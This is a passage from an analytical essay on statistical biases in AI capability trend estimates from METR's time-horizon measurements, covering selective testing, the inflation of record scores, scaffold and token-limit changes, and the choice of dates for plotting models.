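Here $\lambda_0(t)$ is a baseline rate, $g$ is a function that the analyst chooses, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the characteristics affect visits. The method weights each measurement by $1/\lambda_i(t)$, so a patient who is twice as likely to visit counts half as much per visit. For the covariance surface, it weights each pair of measurements by the product of their individual weights. In simulations where visits depended on the outcome, Sang and colleagues obtained much more accurate estimates with this method than with existing ones.

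A released model is a single point, so the analyst would use its probability of being tested instead of a visit rate. Suppose 24 models are released, half above the trend and half below, with the scatter of 0.3 in log horizon used earlier. An evaluator correctly identifies the stronger half from the developers' published scores, then tests all 12 of those models and only 4 of the others. The tested models are on average 0.12 above the trend, which makes the estimated level 13% too high. Giving each of the 4 weaker models a weight of 3 removes this bias, but the 16 tested models then provide only as much information as 12 equally weighted ones.

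Selection affects the slope if it changes over time. If the evaluator tested every model at first but only above-trend models a year later, the bias would grow from zero to 0.24. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the estimated growth rate over that year would be about 12% too high.

Weighting assumes that the recorded characteristics include everything that affects both testing and capability, and that every model has some chance of being tested. Sang and colleagues point out that the equivalent assumptions for patients cannot be verified from the observed data. In AI, the second assumption fails for internal models that outsiders can never test, and no weight can make public models represent them. Weighting also cannot recover withheld benchmark scores if developers decided what to publish after seeing the results.

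To estimate the weights, an analyst would need a list of every release, tested or not, and what the evaluator knew about each one before choosing which to test. Useful details would include the developer, the published scores, whether the model weights were available and any planned risk assessment. METR names only some of the recent models it has not measured. Even with a full list, the weighted average would describe a typical release rather than the frontier. To estimate the frontier, the analyst needs information about the best models, including those that were not measured.

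### Modelling testing and results together

When testing depends on capability in ways the records don't show, the analyst can include the decision to test in the statistical model. In this version for released models, $v_j$ is how far model $j$ lies from the trend:

$$y_j = f(x_j) + v_j + e_j, \qquad P(\text{tested}_j) = \Phi(a + \gamma v_j + \delta z_j).$$

The first equation is the one for a single series of releases. In the second, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_j$ is some other influence on testing. If $\gamma$ is positive, evaluators are more likely to test stronger models, so an untested model was probably weaker than the trend implies. In a medical study, a similar term would link each patient's underlying health to the rate of visits or the chance of dropping out.

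Estimating $\gamma$ well requires a $z_j$ that affects testing but has no direct connection with capability. One candidate is whether any provider meets METR's requirements for open-weight models, which include retaining no data from the private tasks. This is partly luck, although better models probably attract more providers. Without a suitable $z_j$, the estimate of $\gamma$ depends on the assumed normal distribution, and the 26 models in METR's public data are too few to check that assumption.

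A more practical approach is to use other evidence about the untested models. Capability on Ho and colleagues' scale predicts log horizons well, so an analyst could estimate a missing horizon from the model's ECI and enter the estimate with a suitably large error. This works if, among models with the same ECI, whether a model was tested is unrelated to its horizon.

Models that exceed the suite's range need different treatment. Murphy and colleagues describe a method by Shi and others for patients who drop out or die, which assumes that their missing values were below a threshold. For METR's suite, an analyst would instead assume that a missing horizon was above the suite's limit. Analysts should do this only where there is evidence that the suite was too easy for the model, since a horizon may also be missing because METR had no time to test the model.

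### Why record scores run high

Many capability charts show only the models that set a new record. Suppose that $J$ equally capable models have log horizons measured with independent normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest measurement exceeds their true level on average by

$$m_J\,\sigma,$$

where $m_J$ is the expected maximum of $J$ standard normal draws. For five models, $m_J$ is 1.163. With an error of 0.64, the figure used earlier for Opus 4.6, the expected excess is 0.74, or a factor of about 2.1 in time horizon.

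This bias is smaller when some of the error is shared. A shared error shifts all five measurements equally, so it does not affect which one is highest, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. Only the independent part of the error, with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, contributes to the bias, which is therefore $m_J\,\sigma_e$. The table shows how far the best score overstates the true horizon when the total error is 0.64.

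| Equally capable models | Independent errors | Half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | factor of 1.4 | factor of 1.3 |
| 5 | factor of 2.1 | factor of 1.7 |
| 10 | factor of 2.7 | factor of 2.0 |

Real differences between models also reduce the bias. If five models' true capabilities scatter by 0.3 and their errors are independent, the highest measurement overstates the best model's horizon by a factor of about 1.6. It overstates the top scorer's own horizon by a factor of nearly 2, because the top scorer is often not the best model.

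Smoothing a series of records does not remove their upward bias, because a smoother averages errors and these errors are positive on average. If the records are 0.74 too high on average, the curve through them is too. The curve may still look precise, because smoothing removes the scatter between records.

A constant bias would leave the slope correct, but METR's errors have grown. The standard error was about 0.25 for o3 and 0.64 for Opus 4.6, released ten months later. Suppose each was the highest of five equally capable models with independent errors of these sizes. The bias would then have grown by 0.65 doublings, making a true doubling time of 4.3 months look like 3.4. If the models' errors shared half their variance, it would look like 3.6. METR's errors are highly correlated and there were probably fewer than five equal contenders, so the real effect should be smaller.

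Opus 4.6's record score attracted a lot of attention despite its uncertainty. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the score contributed a lot to the impression that progress was accelerating. In response to such readings, METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

The slope of the series of records can also change when the lead passes from one company to another, as nostalgebraist thinks it did from OpenAI to Anthropic.

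Analysts can avoid the bias by keeping every measured model in the analysis and estimating the frontier from simulated sets of true capabilities, as described earlier. A simpler option is to choose the leading model using half of the task families and estimate its horizon from the other half, so that luck on the first half doesn't carry over to the estimate. This makes the estimate less precise and doesn't remove errors common to both halves, such as a systematic mistake in the human times.

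### Test conditions that change with the date

A model's score also depends on the software around it, the number of tokens it may use and how much effort evaluators put into finding a set-up that brings out its full ability, which is called elicitation. If these conditions improve over time, later models get an advantage that looks like progress in the models themselves.

The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the real-world gain between April and December 2025 came from the agent software Claude Code and Codex, which METR was not testing. METR now lists both on its page among the scaffolds it can choose for a new model. If METR starts using them, measured horizons could jump because of the scaffold rather than the newest model's weights.

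For example, suppose new agent software makes every horizon 1.5 times longer, and evaluators adopt it halfway through a two-year series of evenly spaced releases. If the models' own doubling time is 4.3 months, a straight line fitted to the series would give 3.7 months. Smoothing would spread the jump over several months and make it look like a gradual acceleration.

To separate the two effects, evaluators need to test old and new models with both kinds of software. METR did a limited version of this with its enlarged suite, running three models in both Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119. These differences are small, but we can't infer from them how results would change with Claude Code or Codex. A newer model may gain more from such software than an older one, so a single correction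 might not suit both.

Such comparisons are possible only while the old models remain available. METR tested o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on the new tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew the models, so these two models' results come from older software than the rest of the updated series. Testing a few current models with both the old and new set-ups at each change would prevent more such gaps.

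METR limits the tokens and time for each run and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. A limit that was generous for an early model could cut off a later one that reasons at length, making progress look slower. Raising the limit over time could make progress look faster. Evaluators could check for these effects by publishing each model's score at half and full token budget. Elicitation effort is harder to record, but reporting the number of staff hours and set-ups tried would help.

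Whether to remove these effects depends on the question. Someone studying how model weights have improved should hold the conditions fixed. An employer who wants to know what AI systems can do should count better software as part of the progress.

### Release date, test date and training date

One model can have several dates, and a smoother gives different results depending on which one the analyst uses.

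| Date | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Release | What could the public use at the time? |
| Test | Which software, limits and version of a hosted service did the evaluator use? |
| Publication of the result | What could a forecaster have known? |
| End of training | How quickly were developers producing more capable models? |

The release date is the natural choice for a history of public AI capability, but judging a past forecast requires the date each measurement was published. In January 2026, a forecaster using METR's page would have found no time horizon for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released the previous November. METR's result appeared 11 weeks after the release, and at a doubling time of 4.3 months, horizons grow by about half in that time.

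Models should be plotted by release date rather than test date, because plotting a new test of an old model at today's date would make the frontier appear to fall. The test date should still be recorded as one of the test conditions, so that an analyst can check whether scores shift when the software changes.

Training dates would suit a study of the pace of research, but developers seldom publish them, and the gap between training and release varies. If the standard deviation of that gap is two months, dating models by release adds a scatter of about 0.32 to their log horizons. This is as large as the scatter between models assumed in the earlier examples, so differences in release schedules could appear in a smoother's estimates as differences in capability.

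Internal models have no release date. METR's chart of Anthropic's progress includes some, and dprkay noticed that two of them share dates with public models. dprkay inferred that each pair came from the same pre-trained model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. If dprkay is right, an analyst studying training should group each pair as versions of one model, because treating them as separate advances would count the same pre-training run twice.
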